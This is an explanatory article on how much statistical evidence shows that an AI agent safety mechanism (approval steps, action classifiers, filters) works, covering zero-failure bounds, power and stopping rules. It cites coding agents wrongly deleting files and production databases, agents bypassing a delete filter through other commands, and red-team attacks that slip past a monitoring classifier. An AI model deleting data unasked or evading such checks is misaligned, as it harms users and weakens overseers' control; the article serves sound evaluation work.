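# How much evidence shows that an AI agent safety mechanism works

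## What it means to show that a safety mechanism works

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions as well as producing text. It can run programs, edit files, send messages or make purchases, and some of these actions cannot be undone. A safety mechanism is anything developers add to an agent or its surroundings to make harmful actions less frequent or less damaging. Developers test a mechanism and report that it cut the rate of harmful actions, sometimes to zero. How much such a report proves depends on how many times the agent ran, what counted as harm, how closely the test resembled real use, and what someone plans to do based on the result. Rare, severe failures are the hardest to assess, because a test of ordinary size may contain none of them even when the agent is unsafe.

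### Agents and mechanisms

"AI agent" has no standard definition. OpenAI, quoted in *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), calls agents systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the language model directs its own steps and tool use. Lassiter and Bent treat being an agent as a matter of degree, along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. Because the term covers such different systems, a result for a program that calls one tool on request may not hold for a system that works alone for hours.

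*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parts of a coding agent work together. The user sets a task, and the model proposes an action, such as a file edit or a typed command. A surrounding program, called the harness, carries out the action and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next action. One session may repeat this loop hundreds of times.

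Developers can intervene at several points in the loop. Safety training changes the model beforehand so that it proposes fewer harmful actions. An input filter checks what the model reads. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a probe scans web pages, files and command output for text meant to hijack the agent and adds a warning when it finds any, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A monitor checks what the agent does. Claude Code also has a classifier, a second model that blocks proposed actions it judges dangerous before they run. A permission limit makes some actions impossible, for instance by confining the agent to a sandbox with no access to the rest of the machine. An approval step pauses the agent and leaves the decision to a person. It is the only kind of control that does so, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction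 Problem* (2026).

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "safeguard" for any protective measure intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm. A measure counts as a safeguard because of its purpose, so whether it actually prevents harm is a separate, empirical question.

### Failures, severity and trials

A failure is the harmful event that a test counts, and testers need to define it before they start. "The agent deletes data" is too broad a definition, since users often want data deleted. When Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, they excluded cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic graded real coding sessions on two scales from 0 to 10, one for the severity of the harm and one for how explicitly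 the user had asked for the action.

Severity is how bad the event is. On Anthropic's scale, 0 is a fully reversible action such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 is comparable to deleting rows from a production database (the live one that customers depend on), and 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company. Wrongful deletions cover much of that range. Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered, 31% described harm that was easy to reverse and 40% described harm that was partly or wholly permanent. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes one of the worse cases, in which the loss led to a 30-hour outage for a rental management platform and its customers. If a test counts the loss of a scratch file the same as the loss of a production database, the total can fall while the worst events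 remain as frequent as before.

The failure rate is the share of trials in which the defined event happens, under stated conditions. It cannot be calculated from a collection of incidents. The 290 reports show what goes wrong, but nobody knows how many sessions ended without trouble.

What it means for a mechanism to work also depends on the test conditions. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a harm rate depends not only on the model but also on the procedure used to bring out the harm, the scoring rule, the threat the testers have in mind and how they sample. For example, in the tests Anthropic described when it introduced the feature, its classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions but only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data. Neither figure is the agent's failure rate, because a miss rate is a share of dangerous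 actions and most runs contain none. If an agent attempted one dangerous action in every 1,000 runs and the classifier missed 17% of them, harm would follow in roughly one run in 6,000.

A trial is one independent chance for the failure to occur. It may be a prompt, a run, a task or a whole attack campaign, and a reported failure rate means little unless the testers say which. Kaur counts a hundred probes as one trial if an expert adapts each probe to the model's last reply, because the probes are then not independent. The choice of unit can change a conclusion drastically. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with four steps, where testers start the agent ten times at each step and it fails every time. The testers want 97.5% confidence that an agent making repeated attempts has at most a 1% chance of finishing the whole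 task. The forty results support that claim for a campaign of at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 attempts if the agent keeps the steps it has already completed.

### An approval step and 200 clean runs

In an invented example, a team runs a coding agent 200 times in a simulated workplace without an approval step, and the agent wrongly deletes data in 6 of those runs. The team then adds an approval step and runs the agent another 200 times, and it wrongly deletes data in none of them. A trial here is one complete run of a task from a fresh start, and a failure is any deletion of data that the user had not asked the agent to delete.

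The numbers in the example are made up, but the failure is plausible. Of the 207 reports in which Zhong and colleagues found confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 39% involved deletion. In the example, the observed failure rate drops from 3% to zero. Is that drop enough to show that the approval step works?

The evidence a team needs depends on what it wants to do next. It may only be deciding whether to turn on an approval step in an agent that it will run either way. Fairly weak evidence can then justify turning the step on, as long as it disrupts work very little, because a step that does nothing would only waste some clicks. The team needs to measure that disruption too. In Anthropic's tests, the fast first stage of its classifier blocked 8.5% of harmless actions when used alone. Adding a slower second stage reduced that to 0.4%, but the share of real dangerous actions that got through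 rose from 6.6% to 17%.

Choosing between an approval step and another mechanism takes more evidence, because the team has to test both against the same failures under the same conditions. Anthropic's comparison of human approval with its classifier is a good example. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed.

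The result leaves little doubt about which of the two mechanisms to choose in that setting, but it may not hold in others. The testers were not working on their own projects, and they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. A developer who could lose a live database might read the prompts more carefully, or might be just as bored. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

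A team needs the strongest evidence when the mechanism is its reason for permitting a deployment it would otherwise refuse, such as letting an agent touch the production database because there is an approval step. A similar decision arises when a company wants to remove human checks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements once agents have demonstrated reliability, which makes the quality of that demonstration critical. A mistake in either decision exposes people to a danger they would not otherwise have faced.

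Kaur turns this into a rule. Let *L* be how many times as bad it is to deploy an unsafe system as to delay unnecessarily, and let *O* be the odds, before the test, that the system is unsafe. Deployment is then justified only if the test result multiplies those odds by 1/(*L* × *O*) or less. If an unsafe deployment is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start out even, the test result has to reduce the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of at least a hundred. The value of *L* is often a guess, but the rule explains why a test that amply justifies switching on an approval step may fall far short of justifying access to a production database.

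### Comparison and certification

These decisions depend on two different statistical questions. In a comparison, testers ask whether the mechanism lowered the failure rate, and by how much. The size of the change is called the effect size, and testers can state it in percentage points or as a proportion of the original rate. In certification, testers ask whether the remaining failure rate is low enough. To answer this, they calculate an upper bound, which is the highest failure rate still compatible with the data at a stated level of confidence, and check that it falls below a threshold they fixed in advance.

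A mechanism can do very well on one question and badly on the other. Anthropic's classifier easily beat the human testers, yet it let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, so anyone who needed a guarantee that fewer than 1% would get through would have to reject it. Conversely, if an agent fails extremely rarely with or without an approval step, a large test may show that the agent's failure rate is acceptably low without showing whether the step helps. Kaur notes that a test can be too small to detect a difference between two models but still large enough to put a useful bound on one model's harm rate.

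In the invented example, the comparison uses all 400 runs, but certifying the agent with its approval step relies on only the 200 runs that included that step. The 6 deletions in the other group do not help establish how low the deletion rate is with the approval step, although they make the drop to zero look impressive. Deciding whether to add a mechanism, or which of two to use, mostly requires comparison, while permitting a deployment requires certification.

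"Certify" has a specific meaning in statistics that is easy to confuse with its meaning elsewhere. A statistician who certifies a failure rate follows a rule that has a known, limited chance of passing an unsafe system. In the version that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use, the chance that the rule ever passes a system must not exceed a stated figure for any system whose risk is above the threshold. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on evaluating machine-learned control policies, gives an example in which about 45 simulated episodes without a failure are enough to certify a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence.

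In law and commerce, certification is an act by an organisation. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from two international standards bodies, defines it as a third party's statement that an object meets specified requirements. When a developer makes such a statement about its own product, the vocabulary calls it a declaration. Neither is in itself a legal guarantee, and the requirements don't have to include a failure rate. According to the International Accreditation Forum's *What is certification?* (2021), people most often associate certification with ISO 9001 and ISO 14001, standards for how an organisation manages quality and its effects on the environment. A company can therefore hold a certificate even if nobody has measured how often its agent deletes the wrong files.

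### From the test to real use

Even a statistically sound result describes only the test. Kaur argues that it applies to real use only if the test conditions represent the conditions of use, the result holds beyond the exact scenarios tested, and the test contains enough independent trials.

Test conditions need to represent the conditions of use because an agent might do harm only in a situation that is very rare in the test but constant in use. Such an agent could get through a test of any length without a failure and still fail nearly every day in use. Without some assumption that links the test to use, a test with no failures therefore places no limit on the failure rate in use. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume that an agent in deployment never has a better chance of completing a dangerous step than it had in the test, whatever has happened up to that point. They call this the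 transport assumption and state that the test does not check it.

Simulated tests of an approval step may not predict how well it works in real use, because real people may not behave like the simulated approver. If the team scripted the approver to refuse every deletion the user had not requested, 0 failures in 200 runs was almost guaranteed. Real users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic. Most of those prompts were presumably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. Tests with planted commands give stronger evidence. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after fifty or more earlier prompts. More runs with the scripted approver would not reveal this problem, because the script applies the same rule however many prompts came before.

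Results also have to hold beyond the scenarios that the testers chose. A filter that blocks the standard delete command, `rm`, will pass any test in which the agent uses `rm`. But Zhong and colleagues describe how agents can get the same effect through other commands, such as Python's `os.remove`, so the filter may not prevent agents from deleting files. The usual safeguard is a held-out test, whose scenarios differ from those the developers used to build or tune the mechanism. After Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, shared successful attacks on the Claude Code classifier, Anthropic strengthened it, and Apollo tested it again with attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The classifier now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. This is much better evidence of a general improvement than a retest on the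 shared attacks would have been. However, the attacks were still synthetic, and Anthropic warns against treating the remaining miss rate as the rate on real traffic.

The strength of the evidence also depends on the number of independent trials. If the 200 runs in the example are ten tasks with small changes of wording, they provide less information than 200 unrelated tasks would. Even if *n* trials are fully independent and none fails, the true failure rate could still be above zero, with a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n*. For the comparison between the two groups, the number of runs determines the study's power, which is the probability of detecting a reduction of a given size if the reduction is real.

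## What a test with no failures proves

In the invented example, the team ran its agent 200 times with an approval step and saw no wrongful deletions. The agent may never delete anything it shouldn't, or it may occasionally do so and have passed 200 runs by luck. The test alone can't show which is true, but the team can use the result to calculate how high the failure rate could plausibly be.

### The rule of three

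Let *p* be the agent's true failure rate, and suppose the runs are independent. Each run ends without a failure with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* runs in a row do so with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the agent failed in 5% of runs, the chance of 200 clean runs would be about 1 in 28,500, so the team can rule that rate out. If it failed in 0.1% of runs, the chance would be 82%, and a clean result would surprise nobody. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which the chance of a clean result is exactly 5%:

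(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 for *p* gives the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 1.49% for 200 runs. The rule of three approximates this bound. Taking natural logarithms of both sides of the equation gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is close to 3/*n*, or 1.5% for 200 runs.

If the team then runs the agent 10,000 times a day, a failure rate of 1.49% would mean about 149 wrongful deletions a day. The test found no failures, which is consistent with a rate that high and also with a rate of zero.

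The usual reference for the rule is a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Medical writers had discussed the rule since 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, and drug regulators also use it. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were then reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications.

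The shortcut always gives a slightly higher figure than the exact formula. In Browne and Eddings (2002), *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, Browne reports that it exceeds the exact figure by 7.8% for 20 trials and about 2% for 80. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the shortcut for more than 30 trials, while Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial*, prefers at least 100. The exact formula is easy to compute but also easy to get wrong. Browne's letter has 0.95 in place of 0.05, which would make the bound for 200 runs nearly 60 times too low.

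Some other common calculations are worse than the shortcut. Textbooks often calculate a margin of error from the normal distribution, but with no failures that margin is zero, so the calculated upper bound is zero too. This is one reason *CORE-RL* uses exact bounds. Some people assume that the next trial would have failed and report 1/(*n* + 1), or about 0.5% for 200 runs. Scholz shows that this is an upper bound with only 63% confidence. Statistical software may also print a two-sided 95% interval, which uses half of the allowed 5% error for an unneeded lower bound. This makes the upper bound higher than necessary, at 1.83% for 200 clean runs.

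### How many trials a low failure rate takes

The same equation gives the number of trials without a failure that a team needs to lower the upper bound to a chosen rate. In 1934, Clopper and Pearson extended the reasoning to tests with some failures. Their 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which there is a 5% chance of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer.

| Failure rate to rule out | No failures, 99% confidence | No failures, 95% | One failure, 95% | Two failures, 95% | Three failures, 95% |
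|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 459 | 299 | 473 | 628 | 773 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 | 7,752 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,050 | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 | 77,535 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 460,515 | 299,572 | 474,385 | 629,578 | 775,364 |
| 1 in a million | 4,605,168 | 2,995,731 | 4,743,863 | 6,295,792 | 7,753,655 |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more trials, but ruling out a much lower failure rate takes many more. If one run of a coding task takes ten minutes, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in a million takes 57 years on one machine, or three weeks on a thousand machines. The runs would also have to be independent.

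A single failure raises the number of trials needed by more than half. In the example from *CORE-RL*, ruling out a 5% failure rate with 90% confidence takes 45 episodes with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three. With 100 failures it takes 2,275 episodes, an observed failure rate of 4.4%. A system whose failure rate is only slightly below the threshold therefore needs a very long test to show it.

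Requiring a perfect score also rejects many good systems. Suppose the threshold is one failure in 1,000 runs and the agent fails once in 10,000. It still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 runs. If the testers plan 7,752 runs from the start and accept up to three failures, the same agent passes 99% of the time, and an agent that fails at the threshold rate still has at most a 5% chance of passing.

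### False certification

False certification means passing a system as safe because the test happened not to trigger its failures. Kaur calculates how often this would happen with existing sets of test prompts. AdvBench, one of the best known, has 520 prompts. If a model's true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures is 0.999^520, or 59%. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 95%. At 1 in 100, it is 0.5%, so AdvBench is large enough to expose a model that fails that often.

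The team's 200 runs are weaker evidence. An agent that wrongly deletes data once in 1,000 runs would get through 200 runs without a failure 82% of the time. At 10,000 runs a day, that agent would make about ten wrongful deletions daily.

Zero failures in 520 trials gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, on the failure rate. A developer who reports that bound for a model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 has said nothing false, but it is a mistake to read "no harmful outputs" as proof that the model meets a standard of 1 in 1,000 or better. Kaur points out that publishing the bound takes a developer little effort, since calculating it requires only the number of trials and the number of failures.

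### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

A test with no failures can be strong evidence about one failure rate and almost no evidence about another. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of the result if the system is unsafe, divided by its probability if the system is safe. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. A ratio of 0.1 means the odds that the system is unsafe should fall to a tenth of what they were.

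To calculate the ratio, testers have to define "unsafe" and "safe" as specific failure rates. Kaur compares an unsafe rate with half that rate, because safety reports often claim a 50% improvement. With 520 trials and an unsafe rate of 1 in 1,000, the ratio for a clean result is (0.999/0.9995)^520, which is 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should lower the probability of the unsafe one from 50% to 44%. With an unsafe rate of 1 in 100, the ratio is 0.07 and the probability falls from 50% to 7%.

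The next table applies the same calculation to several rates and adds the result of a test with one failure in 520 trials.

| Unsafe rate, compared with half that rate | No failures in 520 trials | One failure in 520 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 14 to 1 for the safer rate | 6.8 to 1 for the safer rate |
| 1 in 200 | 3.7 to 1 for the safer rate | 1.8 to 1 for the safer rate |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 to 1 for the safer rate | 1.5 to 1 for the unsafe rate |
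| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 to 1 for the safer rate | 1.95 to 1 for the unsafe rate |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.003 to 1 for the safer rate | 1.995 to 1 for the unsafe rate |

A test with no failures is more informative when testers would expect an unsafe system to fail several times. If an unsafe system fails at a rate of 1 in 100 trials, they would expect about five failures in 520 trials, so even a result with one failure counts in the system's favour. If an unsafe system fails so rarely that it would nearly always complete the test without failing, a result with no failures does little to distinguish it from a safe one.

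In a test of 520 runs, one failure and no failures are equally strong evidence, in opposite directions, when the unsafe rate is about 1.33 in 1,000. Below that rate, one failure is stronger evidence than no failures. Above about 2.7 in 1,000, one failure favours the safer rate. Both thresholds depend on the number of runs. With 200 runs, the first rises to about 3.5 in 1,000.

All these ratios concern how often a system fails. Kaur notes that a failure testers can reproduce also shows that the system is capable of the harmful act. A test with no failures can hardly ever rule out that capability, because a system that can commit the act but rarely does will usually pass.

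The upper bound is closely related to the likelihood ratio. Eddings, in the letters by Browne and Eddings, observes that if a system's failure rate equals the exact 95% bound, a clean result is 20 times less likely than it would be for a system that never fails. This comparison is with a perfect system, and a team learns much less from the same test about whether its agent fails once in 1,000 runs or once in 2,000.

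### The cost of a wrong approval

Kaur's rule for deployment limits the likelihood ratio to 1/(*L* × *O*), where *L* is the relative loss from a wrong approval and *O* is the prior odds that the system is unsafe.

After the test, the odds that the system is unsafe are *O* times the likelihood ratio. Deploying is the better choice if those odds, multiplied by how much worse the bad outcome is, come to no more than 1.

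The team can apply this to its 200 clean runs. Suppose it considers a failure rate of 1 in 100 unsafe and 1 in 200 acceptable. The likelihood ratio is then 0.37. If the team started with even odds, it can justify deployment only if an unsafe deployment is less than 2.7 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. That may be true for an agent that tidies up scratch files, but surely not for one that can erase a company's customer records.

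With *L* at 100 and even odds, the likelihood ratio has to be 0.01 or less. That takes 915 clean trials when the unsafe rate is 1 in 100, 9,204 when it is 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 when it is 1 in 10,000. Certifying a mechanism against severe failures is therefore harder for two reasons, since severe failures raise *L* and people usually insist on a lower rate for them.

The prior odds matter just as much as the cost. If the team had good reason before the test to think there was only a one in ten chance that the agent was unsafe, it would need 478 clean trials instead of 915. The definition of "safe" matters too. If a safe agent is one that fails 1 in 10,000 times instead of 1 in 200, and an unsafe agent still fails 1 in 100 times, 463 clean trials are enough at even prior odds, because the two rates are easier to tell apart. A developer can make the test easier by adjusting any of these numbers,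 so a reader of the result needs to know all of them.

### How much the prior decides

Testers who always calculate a 95% upper bound this way, on tests they planned in advance, will get a bound that is too low at most 5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular agent's failure rate is below 1.49%. To calculate that probability, testers need a prior distribution, which is the probability they gave each failure rate before the test. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the test result to give a posterior distribution, which is the updated probability of each rate.

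The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *n* clean runs, there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/(*n* + 1)), or about 3/(*n* + 1). Jovanovic and Levy published this version of the rule of three in 1997. For 200 clean runs, the exact formula gives 1.48%, almost the same as the ordinary bound.

Testers can also use the posterior distribution to predict the results of future trials. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, argue that users and regulators want this prediction more than a bound on the failure rate, which does not give the probability that a system will run for a year without failing. Under a uniform prior, after *n* trials without a failure, the chance that the next *m* trials will also be free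 of failures is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 200 clean runs, the chance of another 200 is almost exactly 50%, and the chance of a day of 10,000 runs without a wrongful deletion is about 2%.

But hardly anyone holds a uniform prior, which gives a 50% probability to the system failing more than half the time. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much the prior matters with an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Doctors give a new contrast agent, a substance that makes organs visible on scans, to 167 patients, and none has a serious reaction. With a uniform prior, the 95% upper limit on the risk is 1.8%. The old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients. If doctors start by believing that the new one probably has a similar risk, with a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%, the upper limit after the same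 167 patients is 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the limit with a uniform prior.

No neutral prior settles the matter. Statisticians have proposed several priors that are supposed to represent ignorance, but they give different limits when a test has no failures. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative to the uniform prior, puts the limit at just under 1% for the team's 200 runs. Winkler and colleagues show that other priors in the same family can put it as close to zero as anyone likes.

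They conclude that testers should use what they already know, report the whole posterior distribution and show how it changes under other reasonable priors. This is good advice when a close predecessor has a long record, as the contrast agent's did. A new AI agent with a new safety mechanism may have no such predecessor, and the developer who chooses the prior often wants to deploy. An outside reviewer has good reason to ask for the uniform-prior figure as well, and for evidence behind any prior that gives a much lower one.

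The upper bound is not always the more cautious figure, though. One baby was the first to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Putting the rule-of-three bound for the false-positive rate into Bayes' rule gives about a 2% chance that she had the disorder, while using the best estimate of that rate gives about 5%. Similarly, if a monitor has never raised a false alarm, a team that assumes the highest plausible false-alarm rate will be too quick to dismiss the first alarm.

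### Stopping early and testing again after a fix

All the bounds so far depend on what the testers would have done if the agent had failed. If the team plans to stop at the first failure and claim nothing, it can look at the results as often as it likes. If its money runs out after 120 clean runs, the bound for 120 runs is still valid. The bound can become unreliable when a failure leads to another attempt.

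Suppose the agent deletes the wrong file on run 20. The team adjusts the approval step, starts again from zero, gets 200 clean runs and reports an upper bound of 1.5%, leaving out the failed round. If the adjustment did nothing and the true failure rate is 1.5%, each new round of 200 runs has about a 5% chance of being clean. The chance of at least one clean round is 39% over ten rounds and keeps rising with more, so a team that discards its failed rounds can eventually get a clean one without improving the mechanism.

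Littlewood and Wright met this problem in the testing of software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The target was a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 demands with 99% confidence, which takes 4,603 demands without a failure. If the software failed, engineers would have to repair it, and one proposal was to repeat the test on the repaired version as if it were new. This ignores the failure, even though an early failure is evidence that the software is poor. The proposal can still seem strict because it also gives the software no credit for its earlier successes.

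Instead, they keep every demand and every failure in the count. With one failure, the software needs 6,636 demands in total, with two it needs 8,403 and with three 10,042. (A uniform prior lowers each total by one.) After a failure on demand 1,000, the software therefore needs about 5,635 more clean demands, which is longer than the original test. The team with a failure on run 20 needs 315 runs in total for a bound of 1.5%, so it needs 295 more clean runs instead of 199.

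Oddly, this rule can still make the second test shorter than the first. If the reactor software fails at the end of its first test, it needs only about 2,033 more demands without a failure. Littlewood and Wright prefer to set the target as a prediction, such as a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands without a failure. With that kind of target, the test after a failure is always longer than the original one.

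Littlewood and Wright still count a failure against a system after developers have fixed its cause. Developers could reasonably object that the repaired system is better than the one that failed. Littlewood and Wright reply that nobody knows how much better, because a single fault may account for very little of a system's unreliability. They also admit that their method is too lenient in one respect, because their calculations ignore the possibility that a repair introduces a new and worse fault. This omission seems at least as serious for an AI agent, because retraining it to prevent one kind of deletion could change its behaviour elsewhere.

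Even a team that counts every failure can wrongly approve systems too often if it keeps extending the test without a plan. *CORE-RL* suggests adding episodes only while certification still looks achievable. Suppose testers follow this advice using its numbers, stopping at 45 episodes if there are no failures, continuing to 77 if there is one, to 105 if there are two, and to 132 if there are three. Each of these tests has 90% confidence by itself, so a system that fails in 5% of episodes should pass any one of them at most 10% of the time. With four chances, it passes about 20% of the time. A Bayesian posterior would be the same however the testers decided when to stop, but using one does not restore the 10% limit on wrong approvals.

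A team can limit the total chance of a wrong approval by fixing a stopping rule in advance that divides the permitted error among the ways to pass. For example, the rule could pass the agent after 245 runs with no failures, or after 370 runs with one. For an agent with a failure rate of 1.5%, each route has at most a 2.5% chance of a wrong approval, so the total stays within 5%. If the team allowed only one of these routes, it would need 46 fewer runs for the first or 55 fewer for the second.

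Testers who want to check results at any time and stop for any reason can use a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all valid at once with the stated confidence. *AV-AIVAT* (2026), a paper on evaluating game-playing agents, uses one because an ordinary interval does not account for repeated checks. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on methods for explaining how AI models work, gives a simple version that allots a small part of the permitted error to each trial. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a tighter version to bound how often a language model makes things up.

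These formulas suit common failures much better than rare ones. After 200 clean runs at 95% confidence, the simple version gives an upper bound of 19% and the tighter one 12%, compared with 1.49% for a test of fixed size. Most of the gap arises because both formulas use Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound that doesn't account for how little the results vary when failures are rare. With the tighter formula, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about 3.4 million clean trials instead of 2,995.

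## How many runs it takes to show a reduction in failures

A comparison needs two groups of runs, called arms, one with the mechanism and one without. Chance affects the number of failures in both. The number of runs each arm needs depends on how often the agent fails without the mechanism and how much the mechanism lowers that rate.

### Significance, power and sample size

Testers first calculate the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one they observed if the mechanism did nothing. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so a mechanism that does nothing will produce a significant result in at most about one study in 20.

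A study can also miss a real reduction because it has too few runs. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which leaves a one in five chance of missing a reduction of the size they planned for. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true reduction that a study of a given size can detect with that power. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends calculating this before commissioning an evaluation, partly to avoid paying for a test that can detect gains too small to affect any decision.

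Let *p*₁ be the failure rate without the mechanism and *p*₂ the rate with it. The number of runs needed in each arm is approximately

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *z*₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and *z*₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, which makes the first factor about 7.85. The part in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance. The reduction is squared in the denominator, so a smaller reduction takes many more runs to detect.

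If a mechanism halves a 1% failure rate, the part in brackets is 0.0099 + 0.004975, or 0.014875. Dividing by 0.005² gives 595, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 4,670 runs per arm, the figure Kaur reports. A one-sided test, which checks only for a reduction, needs 3,679 runs per arm.

| Failure rate without the mechanism | With the mechanism | Runs per arm | Failures to expect in both arms together |
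|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | about 200 | 59 |
| 1% | 0.5% | about 4,700 | 70 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | about 47,000 | 71 |

Rarer failures require more runs because testers need to see about 60 to 70 failures (last column) before they can reliably tell that a mechanism has halved the rate. For a low failure rate *p*, the formula simplifies to about 47/*p* runs per arm. Ruling out a failure rate of *p* takes only about 3/*p* runs without a failure, so the comparison takes roughly 30 times as many runs across both arms.

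Larger reductions take fewer runs to detect. Showing a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% takes about 1,060 runs per arm, less than a quarter of the number needed to show a drop to 0.5%. But many existing tests are too small to detect even moderate reductions reliably. Kaur simulated comparisons on eight published sets of test prompts, and none had 80% power to detect a drop from 1% to 0.5%. The largest set, with 2,100 items, had 59% power, and AdvBench had 23%.

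### Six deletions against none

In the invented example, the agent wrongly deleted data in 6 of 200 runs without the approval step and in 0 of 200 runs with it. The formula above is unreliable for such small counts, so testers would use Fisher's exact test instead.

If the approval step did nothing, each of the six failures would have been equally likely to occur in either arm. The chance of all six occurring in the arm without the step would then be about (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%. The exact figure is 1.5%, because each failure in that arm leaves one fewer run there in which the next could occur. A two-sided test also counts the opposite result, six failures with the step and none without, which doubles the probability and gives a p-value of 0.03. The reduction is statistically significant.

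The result is only just significant, though. If the agent had deleted data in one run with the approval step, the p-value would have been 0.12. If it had deleted data in five runs instead of six without the step, the p-value would have been 0.06.

The size of the reduction is also very uncertain. The observed drop is 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 6.4 points. The results are compatible with the step preventing anywhere from 15% to 100% of wrongful deletions.

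A team can therefore have good evidence that the step helps without knowing how often the agent still fails. The p-value depends almost entirely on how the failures divide between the arms, while the upper bound on the remaining failure rate depends on how many runs the arm with the step contains. If each arm had 2,000 runs, with six failures without the step and none with it, the p-value would still be 0.03, but the upper bound would be 0.15% instead of 1.5%.

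The team was also rather lucky to get a significant result. If the agent's true failure rate is 3% without the step, and the step works perfectly, 200 runs per arm give a significant result only 56% of the time, because the arm without the step often has fewer than the six failures needed for significance. The study therefore lacked 80% power to detect a reduction of any size. Reaching that power would take about 260 runs per arm for a perfect step and about 1,530 for one that halves the deletions.

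### How large the reduction really is

"The approval step halves wrongful deletions" describes a relative effect. At 10,000 runs a day, halving a 20% failure rate prevents 1,000 failures a day, an absolute reduction of 10 percentage points. Halving a 0.1% rate prevents five a day, an absolute reduction of 0.05 percentage points.

A team needs the absolute effect to weigh the mechanism's benefit against its drawbacks. If the approval step interrupts every run, it interrupts 10 runs per deletion prevented in the first case and 2,000 in the second. The relative effect is more useful for predicting results where failures are more or less common than in the test, but only if the mechanism prevents about the same share of them there. A report should give the failure rates with and without the mechanism, because readers can calculate either effect from them but can't calculate the rates from "50%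 fewer failures".

Significant results from small studies also tend to exaggerate the effect. Suppose the approval step halves wrongful deletions, from 3% to 1.5%. With 200 runs per arm, Fisher's test has only about 9% power to detect this. The smallest difference that can reach significance is six failures against none, or 3 percentage points, which is twice the true reduction. Among significant results that favor the approval step, the average reduction is about 4.1 points, nearly three times the true one. Anyone who hears only about the significant results will think the step works much better than it does.

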